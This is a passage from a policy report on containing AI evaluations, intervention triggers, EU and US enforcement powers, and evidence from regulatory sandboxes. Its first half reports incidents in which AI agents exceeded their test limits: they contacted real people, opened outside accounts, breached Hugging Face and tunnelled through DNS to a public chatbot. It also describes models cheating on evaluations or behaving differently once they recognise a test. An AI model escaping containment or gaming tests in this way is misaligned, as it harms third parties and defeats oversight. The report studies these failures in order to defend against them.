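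Another option is to build an imitation of the internet and fill it with invented people. The behaviour that AISI found by accident in July has already appeared in simulations. On 28 September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than the company's earlier models did. The simulations put no real maintainer at risk, but a capable model may recognise the imitation and behave differently, as the agent that identified the institute in April suggests.

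For most purposes, an authority should accept a somewhat less realistic test, because an underestimate in a known direction is manageable, while the harm from an agent loose on the internet cannot be bounded in the same way. The authority can publish the offline score as a minimum, state which tools the model lacked, and lower its threshold to allow for the difference.

### What the institute changed

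After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work in the week of 1 October. That week, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made the three changes promised in August, with support from the NCSC.

The institute tightened internet access on its cyber ranges by applying the fine-grained network controls it already used in other evaluations. Staff now have to justify internet access for a test, where previously it was the default. This is the most important change because it prevents an agent from reaching strangers whether or not anyone is watching.

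It also introduced live monitoring of evaluations, which can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, such monitoring could have stopped the main sequence on the first day. Instead, the agent was discovered because it chose a conspicuous route, and it might have gone unnoticed if it had used an ordinary connection.

The institute now designs evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limits in advance how far it could get. It also runs extra checks to confirm that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way. These checks also improve the measurements, because a task with a faulty prompt is a poor measure of a model's skill.

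The institute called all this a first phase, and it referred to "most" evaluation activity, not all. In August it had also begun to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. Evaluations had normally run with open internet access and no live monitoring, so the July agents may not have been the first to overstep. The institute also intended to commission an independent review from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, but they had not yet agreed on its scope.

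The August commitments do not require anyone outside the institute to approve a high-risk test. The institute therefore decides both how much access an agent needs and how much risk that access creates for the public. Requiring an NCSC official to approve each use of the open internet would be a simple check. Few tests should need open internet access, so the delay would be small.

### The Australian checklist

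On 12 November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers higher-risk tests of cyber capabilities, where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where evaluators have weakened the model's safeguards. It does not cover agents in everyday use, and a public body testing a hiring program would need little of it.

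ASD (2026) had given more general advice on AI agents in July. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) links that advice to the news that models in an OpenAI test had accessed another company's systems. The table combines the main points of the two publications and compares them with the British incident. The points on logging and overlapping controls come from the July advice.

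| What a public body should do | How this compares with AISI in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Have senior leaders authorise the test and manage its risks. | Internet access was the default, so staff did not have to justify it for each test. |
| Work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. | The institute expected agents to download tools and did not foresee that they would target real people. |
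| Limit permissions, and issue short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. | Agents opened outside accounts of their own, which the institute could not simply revoke. |
| Avoid relying solely on prompts or on the model's own safeguards. | The cyber classifiers were off, and the prompt set no rules for using the internet. |
| Monitor the agent continuously and log what it does. | General security monitoring raised the alarm on the fourth day. |
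| Use several overlapping controls. | Once an agent was online, the main protection was other people's caution. |
| Test the emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems. | Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. |
| Apply lessons from incidents and earlier evaluations. | The institute had recently found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. |

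AISI handled the shutdown well, but turning off the test machines did not remove the accounts, messages and files that the agents had left elsewhere. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to delete them and notify the users the agents had contacted. A shutdown plan should therefore name a person responsible for calling each outside platform, the model's developer and any other evaluator using the same model.

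Most of the checklist is ordinary computer security, and many public bodies already employ people who know how to apply it. The unfamiliar part is containing a threat that comes from inside the test, because security teams usually work to keep attackers out of a network.

### Company tests that reached outsiders

The British incident was one of several that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. GovTech Review reports that the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, were supposed to be completing a benchmark. Unlike AISI's agents, they escaped their test environment. In an August technical report, OpenAI traced the behaviour to May and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Evidence of the problem had therefore been in the company's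 test environment for more than two months before the breach.

Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In a smaller incident at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet, although evaluators had told the models they had no access. The invented name of a target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for the simulated one. Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data. Evaluators can prevent such a match by using web addresses that internet standards reserve for examples and tests. They can catch the configuration error by trying to reach an outside address before each run and cancelling the run if they succeed.

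OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers of its models on scope, internet access, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. Developers can impose such terms because evaluators need access to their models. Developers should not use this leverage to make the tests easier to pass, which is another reason for governments to publish their own containment standards.

### The European inquiries and the research exemption

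In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face breach and the attacks on three organisations. The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's first requests to developers of advanced models cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Among other things, the Commission asks whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

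*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the two companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, but it must first show that the AI Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents whether the Act applies as an open question.

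Article 2(8) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the two incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. The exemption exists because researchers need to build and study unfinished models without meeting rules written for finished products, and because a developer that feared a fine for every bad test result might test less.

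The Commission has several possible replies. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. Officials could argue that a developer that let an agent reach outside organisations had assessed those risks badly. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans described much the same theory to Bloomberg. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, so it may apply more clearly to OpenAI's internal prototype than to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had begun releasing Sol to selected partners in June, though a limited release may not count as putting a model on the EU market.

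Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A test in which an agent breaks into a real company has real-world effects, but the companies running it can argue that it falls outside this definition because they never intended their agents to leave the simulation. If that argument succeeds, a company that plans a careful trial with volunteers has to follow the Act's rules, while one that loses control of an agent by accident does not. Lawmakers could avoid this result by applying the exemption only while a test's effects stay inside the test environment.

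Even that amendment would not apply to AISI, a British government body that sells no models. AISI published promptly and planned an outside review, both voluntarily. Britain could require any public body that tests models with their safeguards off to do the same, and to notify the developer on the day it finds a problem.

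## How test results trigger intervention

Tests usually produce a count, such as 2 failures in 200 runs, and rarely show outright that a system is dangerous. Someone then has to decide whether to stop the product, restrict it or let it go ahead. An intervention scenario settles that decision in advance. A complete one describes the expected course of events, the trigger, who decides, what they may do, how long they have, what the company must show before it resumes, and how it can appeal.

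### A scenario for Magpie

Magpie, the invented agent that looks for security holes, has a filter that should keep it out of networks its customer does not own. A scenario for a failure of that filter might look like this, again with made-up figures:

| Part | Magpie's scenario |
|---|---|
| Course of events | While checking a customer's network, Magpie follows a connection to a supplier and breaks into one of the supplier's computers. |
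| Trigger | Before launch, Magpie gets past the filter even once in 299 test runs. After launch, the company confirms one outside break-in, or cannot rule one out within two hours of an alert. |
| Who decides | The company stops the job in question by itself. A duty officer at the competent authority decides within four hours what happens to all other jobs. |
| Permitted action | The officer may delay the launch, suspend every job, have the company cancel Magpie's credentials, and warn the supplier. Only the head of the authority may withdraw the product. |
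| Time limit | The authority has ten working days to judge the company's evidence of a repair. If it misses the deadline, the head must decide within two more. |
| Conditions for resuming | The company explains the cause and repairs the filter. Outside testers then complete 299 new runs without a break-in. |
| Appeal | The company can appeal to an independent panel, which must rule within five working days. The suspension stays in force until then. |

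The course of events has to be specific enough to identify who needs a warning. If the scenario said only that "Magpie causes a cyber incident", nobody would think to keep the suppliers' telephone numbers. The trigger includes break-ins that the company cannot rule out, because proof may take days and Magpie could be inside other networks by then. A duty officer makes the decision because agents also run at weekends. The first attack in AISI's July incident happened on a Saturday.

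The time limit applies to the authority's review, not to the suspension. If the suspension lapsed after ten days, an unrepaired product could return to use because an overworked authority had not reviewed it in time. Without a limit, a small company could go bankrupt while it waited for an answer. Keeping the suspension in force during an appeal is hard on a company that turns out to be right, so the panel has to work quickly.

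### From more testing to withdrawal

An authority can respond to a bad result in several ways, from the mildest to the most severe:

- **More testing** delays the launch and changes nothing else. It suits a result that is worrying but could be due to chance or to a faulty test.
- **Restricted release** limits who can use the system or what it can do. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.
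- **Suspension** stops testing or use until the company has dealt with the problem. EU authorities can suspend a sandbox test in this way.
- **Withdrawal** takes the product off the market. A recall goes further and also stops customers from using copies they already have.

The more disruptive an action is and the harder it is to undo, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A suspicion is enough to justify another week of tests, but withdrawing a medical product that patients rely on requires much stronger evidence. But an authority doesn't have to try milder actions first. If Magpie is inside a hospital's network, the officer should suspend it at once and investigate afterwards.

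Suspending or withdrawing a model has little effect once its weights are public, so an authority has to finish its tests and resolve any dispute over restrictions before the weights are released.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose Magpie breaks into an outside network in a fraction *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

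*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. This explains the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 0.2% |
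| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically none |

Thirty clean runs are compatible with a break-in on nearly one job in ten. An agent that breaks in on 2 percent of jobs would still complete 100 clean runs about one time in eight. At 1,000 jobs a month, that agent would break into about 20 outside networks each month. The 299 clean runs in Magpie's scenario are the fewest that bring the upper bound on the break-in rate below 1 percent.

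The bound depends on several assumptions, and in practice some of them usually fail:

- The runs are independent. If 300 runs consist of 10 tasks repeated 30 times each, and Magpie always does the same thing on the same task, they contain no more information than 10 runs. The bound is then 26 percent.
- The test resembles real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and customers will connect Magpie to networks that no tester thought of.
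- The testers notice every break-in. If their monitoring catches only 80 percent, the bound after 299 clean runs rises from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent.
- The company reports every batch. If the true rate is 2 percent and the company runs five batches of 100, it has a 51 percent chance of at least one clean batch to show the authority.

The authority can easily fix the last of these by requiring the company to register each batch before it starts. It is hardest to check how closely the tests resemble real use, and more runs do not help because they repeat the same unrealistic conditions.

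This method does not work for very rare disasters. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, and even that rate is far too high for an event that could kill many people. An authority therefore has to base its triggers for the worst harms on a model's capabilities and on how many separate safeguards would have to fail.

### The cost of false alarms

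Magpie's launch trigger is strict, and strict triggers also stop fairly safe products. Suppose an authority halts any agent that breaks out at least once in 100 runs. If an agent's true breakout rate is 2 percent, the authority would halt it 87 percent of the time. If the rate is 0.1 percent, which the authority would accept, it would still halt the agent about 10 percent of the time.

If the authority waits for two break-outs, it wrongly halts the better agent only 0.5 percent of the time, but it misses the worse one 40 percent of the time instead of 13 percent. Only more runs can reduce both kinds of error. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, so the authority should make it, not the engineer who designs the test.

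A false alarm about Magpie could leave customers less safe, because nobody is looking for the security holes it would have found while it is suspended. The officer could reduce this risk by letting Magpie keep reporting holes but not try to break in. False alarms also tire staff. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000 and a developer makes 10,000 runs a day, staff will investigate ten false alarms daily, and after a few weeks they may be slow to respond to a real alarm.

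### Scenarios and tiers in the EU's code of practice

For the most powerful general-purpose models, the EU expects developers to write many of the triggers themselves. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how. The code is voluntary. A statement by those who led the drafting, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes the chapter as one way to comply with the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Developers that don't sign the code must still meet those duties and show in some other way that they do.

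Under the code, a developer starts by identifying the systemic risks of its model. It must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer writes "systemic risk scenarios" that describe how the model could lead to the harm. These resemble the "route to harm" line in Magpie's profile, but they aren't intervention scenarios because they don't have to name an authority or an action.

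Developers tie their actions to risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk defined mainly by what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. For cyberattacks, a developer might define the lowest tier as finding known flaws, the next as taking over a neglected computer without help, and the highest as taking over a well-defended company network. The developer states in advance which safeguards each tier requires, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin because the tests may have underestimated the model's abilities or someone may get around a safeguard.

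If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market, and then repeat the assessment. Tests also take place during development. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer's safety framework must include evaluation triggers and forecasting methods before release. A trigger can be an amount of computing power used in training, so that the developer can discover new capabilities before the model is finished.

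CSET calls the chapter a minimum standard of practice and the clearest statement yet of what the EU expects from frontier developers. The main weakness is that each developer defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides what is acceptable, so two companies could put the same hacking skill in different tiers. The AI Office receives the frameworks and can object, but it needs enough expertise to notice when a tier is too lenient.

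Open templates could make frameworks easier to compare. METR (2025) has released a public-domain sample framework, based largely on the code, that includes a section on risk tiers. However, METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company that copied it might still have inadequate safeguards despite having a document in the right format.

A company can also have two sets of triggers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the AI Act and applies alongside its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The same test result could therefore trigger a response under one framework but not the other. It would help if OpenAI stated that the stricter framework always applies.

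### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so a developer's judgement that its own model is safe enough is no longer final. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

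According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, part of its online guide to the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents a provider has supplied are not enough to show whether the provider complies. It can also evaluate a model for possible systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must consult the AI Board, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

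The Commission can demand much wider access than the British and American institutes can. It can require access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, even beyond what the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This is sensible because a developer that knew the tests could prepare the model for them.

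The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best evaluators work for developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence. The regulation allows this choice because such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert.

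Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a model's provider to add safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for providers that intentionally or negligently fail to comply with a requested measure, refuse access, supply misleading information or break the Act's other rules. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million.

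In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings for a fine. Its July regulation allows interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence must show, at first sight, a breach of the Act. A dangerous model would be harder to stop this way if its provider had followed every rule. However, providers have a general duty to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission could probably argue that a provider that left a serious danger in place had breached that duty.

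A provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings that precede a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to *Recital 169*, part of the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the provider's information was misleading, or if the model's risks change significantly.

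These powers include most parts of an intervention scenario but not a numerical trigger. For example, no score on a hacking test requires the Commission to act. The scientific panel could partly fill this gap by publishing which kinds of test results would lead it to issue an alert.

### Who could block a model in the United States

American officials rely on voluntary tests and sometimes informal pressure. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would let the government block a model outright, but none had passed by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes a House bill from July.

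| Proposal | Who could block a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | If a model is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The same | Before release, because an advanced model would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The same | If a model is dangerous; evaluators inside the companies could spot problems during development |
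| House "kill switch" bill | The Department of Homeland Security | When it deems a system capable of "catastrophic harm" |

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, July 2026) says that Representative Lori Trahan's bill could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. Without binding standards, though, developers would have trouble predicting what would get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is clearer, because a company may not release an advanced model until it has approval. But a slow regulator would then delay every launch, even when the new model is safer than the one it replaces.

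The SAFE AI Act draft covers more of the development process than the other two. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It alone could deal well with a model that a company uses internally for months. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and frontier developers release several generations of models in that time.

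Members of two parties sponsored the House bill after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security would hold this power. The department could act on what a system is capable of doing, without waiting for a disaster. But many useful models could cause a catastrophe if misused, so officials would need a narrower test to decide which ones to shut down.

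Whether federal rules should override state AI laws is still disputed. A Senate draft from September combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for developers, but it would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A single national rule is simpler for companies, but a state could no longer step in if the federal regulator failed to act.

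### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In the best-documented case of a test result stopping frontier development, the developer acted without a government order. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then announced new procedures, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes. Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately.

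This trigger is well designed because doubt leads to a pause. A research model set it off on 20 September while working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), the model reached a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot.

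OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August procedure, staff should have paused it about two hours earlier unless they had ruled out a real incident. An authority that reviewed only OpenAI's monitoring would have missed the more serious fault, which was the failure to stop the run promptly.

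After stopping the run, OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use with tools. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having its own testers attack the system further. Work restarted on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment.

Both conditions concern what the company had to achieve, which is better than a fixed number of days. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, making this point about the August pause. She had argued that a laboratory should get enough time to meet a safety standard. But OpenAI did not say how many attacks the repaired system had to withstand. Thirty failed escape attempts, even if independent, would still have been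 consistent with an escape rate of up to 9.5 percent. The company also decided for itself that it had met the conditions.

During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

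EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the changes since the incident. OpenAI trains its frontier research models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape, to find gaps first. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. In September a fault in the shutdown mechanism let the model keep running. Under the new design, such a fault should stop the model.

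### Planning for a loss of control

In a loss-of-control emergency, an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Published government exercises have so far dealt with situations closer to ordinary cybersecurity incidents. In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a tabletop exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry talked through an invented security incident involving an AI system. After a second exercise that September, the agency published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025.

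Those exercises tested how companies and agencies share information, such as whom to call and what to tell them. This would matter in a loss-of-control emergency too, as AISI's six-day delay in telling OpenAI about the July incident showed. But tabletop exercises cannot reveal that an automatic shutdown does not work, which OpenAI found out during a real escape.

A useful drill would use the actual machines. The organisers could have a harmless program imitate an agent that reaches the internet, without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long it takes to stop every copy. They should also run the drill at a weekend and include the outside companies that host the model or the accounts it has opened. A government with the power to shut down models would have to test whether its order reaches someone who can carry it out. As with other tests that find no failures, a shutdown that works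 in all 30 drills could still fail almost one time in ten.

### Fixed triggers or discretion

With a fixed trigger, a company knows beforehand what will happen, and an official cannot easily be talked out of acting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works partly this way. If a model reaches a "High" capability threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the company needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

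The thresholds have had some effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's caution in August, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. But a model that reaches a threshold can still be released. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, are rated Critical for cybersecurity. Reaching the threshold means that safeguards must be good enough, and people in the company still have to judge whether they are.

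Fixed triggers also go out of date. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Some dangers are discovered only when they occur. OpenAI describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the behaviour, improved the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. If staff could have acted only on the old tests, they would have had no grounds for the pause.

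A company can also game a fixed trigger. It can give the model poor tools during the test, stop testing as soon as one batch of results shows no problems, or train the model until it scores just below the threshold. Secret questions and outside testers make this harder. An official with discretion does not have to accept a suspicious score.

Letting officials decide case by case whether to intervene also has dangers. When the government asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, the public could not tell whether officials had acted on a test result or for political reasons. Officials with complete discretion can also decide to do nothing, and a company that wants to launch its model will press them not to intervene.

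A fixed trigger should set the minimum response. For example, one confirmed escape should always stop the run. Officials should be free to do more when they have evidence that the trigger does not cover. To do less, they should have to give written reasons to someone outside both the company and the team that ran the test. Each threshold should also have an expiry date, as in Magpie's profile, so that an authority has to review it before advances in the models make it outdated.

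## Whether these tools reduce harm

When a trigger stops a launch, a test has affected a decision. That makes people safer only if the product would have hurt someone, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing products that went through a test or a sandbox with products that did not.

Comparing companies in a sandbox with those outside it can make the sandbox look more effective than it is, because careful companies may be more likely to apply and the authority may admit the best applicants. Economists call this problem selection. Suppose independent tests find that 5 of 100 hiring programs that went through a sandbox rank women unfairly, compared with 15 of 100 programs from other companies. If the companies in the sandbox would have produced 9 unfair programs without its help, the sandbox prevented 4 failures, and the other 6 in the gap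 come from differences between the companies. The best remedy is a lottery among the applicants, because chance then decides who gets in.

Good evidence therefore needs a measure of harm, a comparison group and a correction for selection. Financial sandboxes have the longest record. The main studies of them use a comparison group and try to correct for selection, but they do not measure harm.

### Money raised by start-ups

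The best-known study is *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020). The FCA admitted 118 of 375 applicants to its sandbox in five rounds between 2016 and 2019, so the study could compare companies that had entered with companies that would enter later. It found that after entry, a company raised about 15 percent more capital over two years, or roughly $700,000, and its chance of raising any capital rose by half. A comparison with similar companies that never entered gave almost the same increase. Of the sandbox companies, 75 percent were still in business, compared with 60 percent of those similar companies.

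The gains were larger for small and young companies, and for funding from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a British start-up. They were smaller for companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law. This pattern suggests that supervision reassured investors and that the FCA's guidance saved companies legal costs. Cornelli and colleagues warn that companies were not admitted at random and that it was too early to judge the effect on consumers. Because the FCA does not publish the names of rejected companies, outside researchers cannot compare narrowly accepted companies with narrowly rejected ones.

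*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same five rounds and found that selection explained more. It matched each sandbox company with a start-up founded in the same year and industry. The sandbox companies employed about 22 people on average, compared with 11 at the matched start-ups, and raised capital in 17 percent of quarters, compared with 13 percent. But they were already ahead when they entered the sandbox. They raised capital in 20 percent of the quarters before entry and 16 percent of the quarters afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

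This evidence suggests that the FCA mostly selected companies that were already strong, rather than strengthening them. However, the funding comparison included only 38 sandbox companies, so it could have missed a real benefit. One estimate of the change after entry is a fall of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6.

Hellmann and colleagues found benefits for other companies. After a company entered the FCA's sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry within two or three quarters, and more of them raised money a year later. Rivals may have copied what the FCA had accepted. This is good for competition, but if a sandbox also helps companies in the comparison group, researchers will underestimate its effect.

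*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) compared nine countries that had introduced financial sandboxes, including Britain, Singapore and Japan, with nine that had not, including the United States, Germany and China. In the countries with sandboxes, total venture investment in financial technology rose by 37.7 percent on average, and the size of the average investment rose by 86.4 percent. Both increases were larger than in the other countries. The number of investments did not change significantly, so the extra money seems to have gone into bigger deals rather than more companies. Governments that adopt sandboxes are often already trying to attract financial start-ups, so some of the money might have come anyway.

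Even deciding which countries have a sandbox is difficult. Ahern counted 19 among the EU's 27 members in 2024, whereas *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) counts 11 among 30 countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. The 2026 paper notes that very different schemes share the name, and it separates supervised live tests from advice programmes and legal exemptions. A researcher who switched from Ahern's list to the later one would have to reclassify at least eight countries as having no sandbox.

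A lender can raise a lot of money while treating its customers badly, and a start-up can fail without having harmed anyone, so neither investment nor survival shows whether the sandbox caught a dangerous product. More investment could still help consumers eventually by giving them cheaper or better products.

### What regulators count

Regulators' own figures don't measure harm reduction either. The South Korean Financial Services Commission's *Overview of Financial Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) credits its scheme with 380 new jobs and 136.4 billion won in venture capital. In the survey behind the World Bank's 2020 review, about half of regulators said live tests had led to a change in regulation, 36 percent said they had fully authorised a firm, and only 7 percent said a firm had changed its business model. The last figure matters for safety because a test that finds a serious hazard should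 usually change what the company sells, though a company can add a safeguard without changing its business model.

The review also found no recorded consumer complaints about sandbox firms in any jurisdiction. Ordinary financial firms receive complaints all the time, so the lack of complaints about sandbox firms probably means that few people were recording them. The World Bank suggested surveying customers after each test, which would at least reach people who had lost money and didn't know whom to tell.

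One American case in the review, involving AI, comes closer to measuring the effect on consumers. Upstart, an online lender, used machine learning and unusual data, such as applicants' education, to decide who could borrow. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had Upstart's model and a traditional one process the same applications. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more borrowers, at interest rates 16 percent lower. Because the applicants were the same, differences between them cannot explain the result. However, a loan does harm if the borrower cannot repay it, and the World Bank noted that the effects of the pandemic were still unknown. The comparison also measured only the product's effect, so it does not show what the sandbox added.

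*Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviews ten years of experience in finance and finds evidence that sandboxes benefit participating firms, but no evidence that they benefit anyone else. Allen has long criticized sandboxes, but this is a fair reading of the studies. Some of the article's doubts about generative AI are less convincing now because they rest on mistakes that models made in 2024, but its argument about sandboxes does not depend on those doubts.

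The most worrying evidence Allen cites is a study by the law professor Doug Sarro of Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Sarro found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from the securities markets, or after it had done consumers serious and public harm. They also kept using sandbox tools to oversee platforms long after the platforms had supposedly left the sandbox. Sarro did not count consumers' losses or compare them with losses elsewhere. But the study suggests that a sandbox can fail even when officials are watching, because they look for the hazards they already know. A risk catalogue could help officials look for unfamiliar hazards, if they used it.

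### A sandbox that counts complaints

Utah's Supreme Court has run a sandbox for legal services since 2020, separately from the state's AI scheme. It lets companies offer legal help through nonlawyers or software, which the usual rules forbid. It also tries to measure harm. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* defines three kinds: a wrong or unsuitable legal result, a legal right the client failed to use because of ignorance or bad advice, and a service the client did not need.

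By the end of June 2022, the office had recorded 11 complaints, or one for every 2,123 services. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) reports that the regulator classed six as involving potential harm, or one for every 3,892 services. LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) reports that the study that published these figures found the new providers did not attract substantially more complaints than lawyers did.

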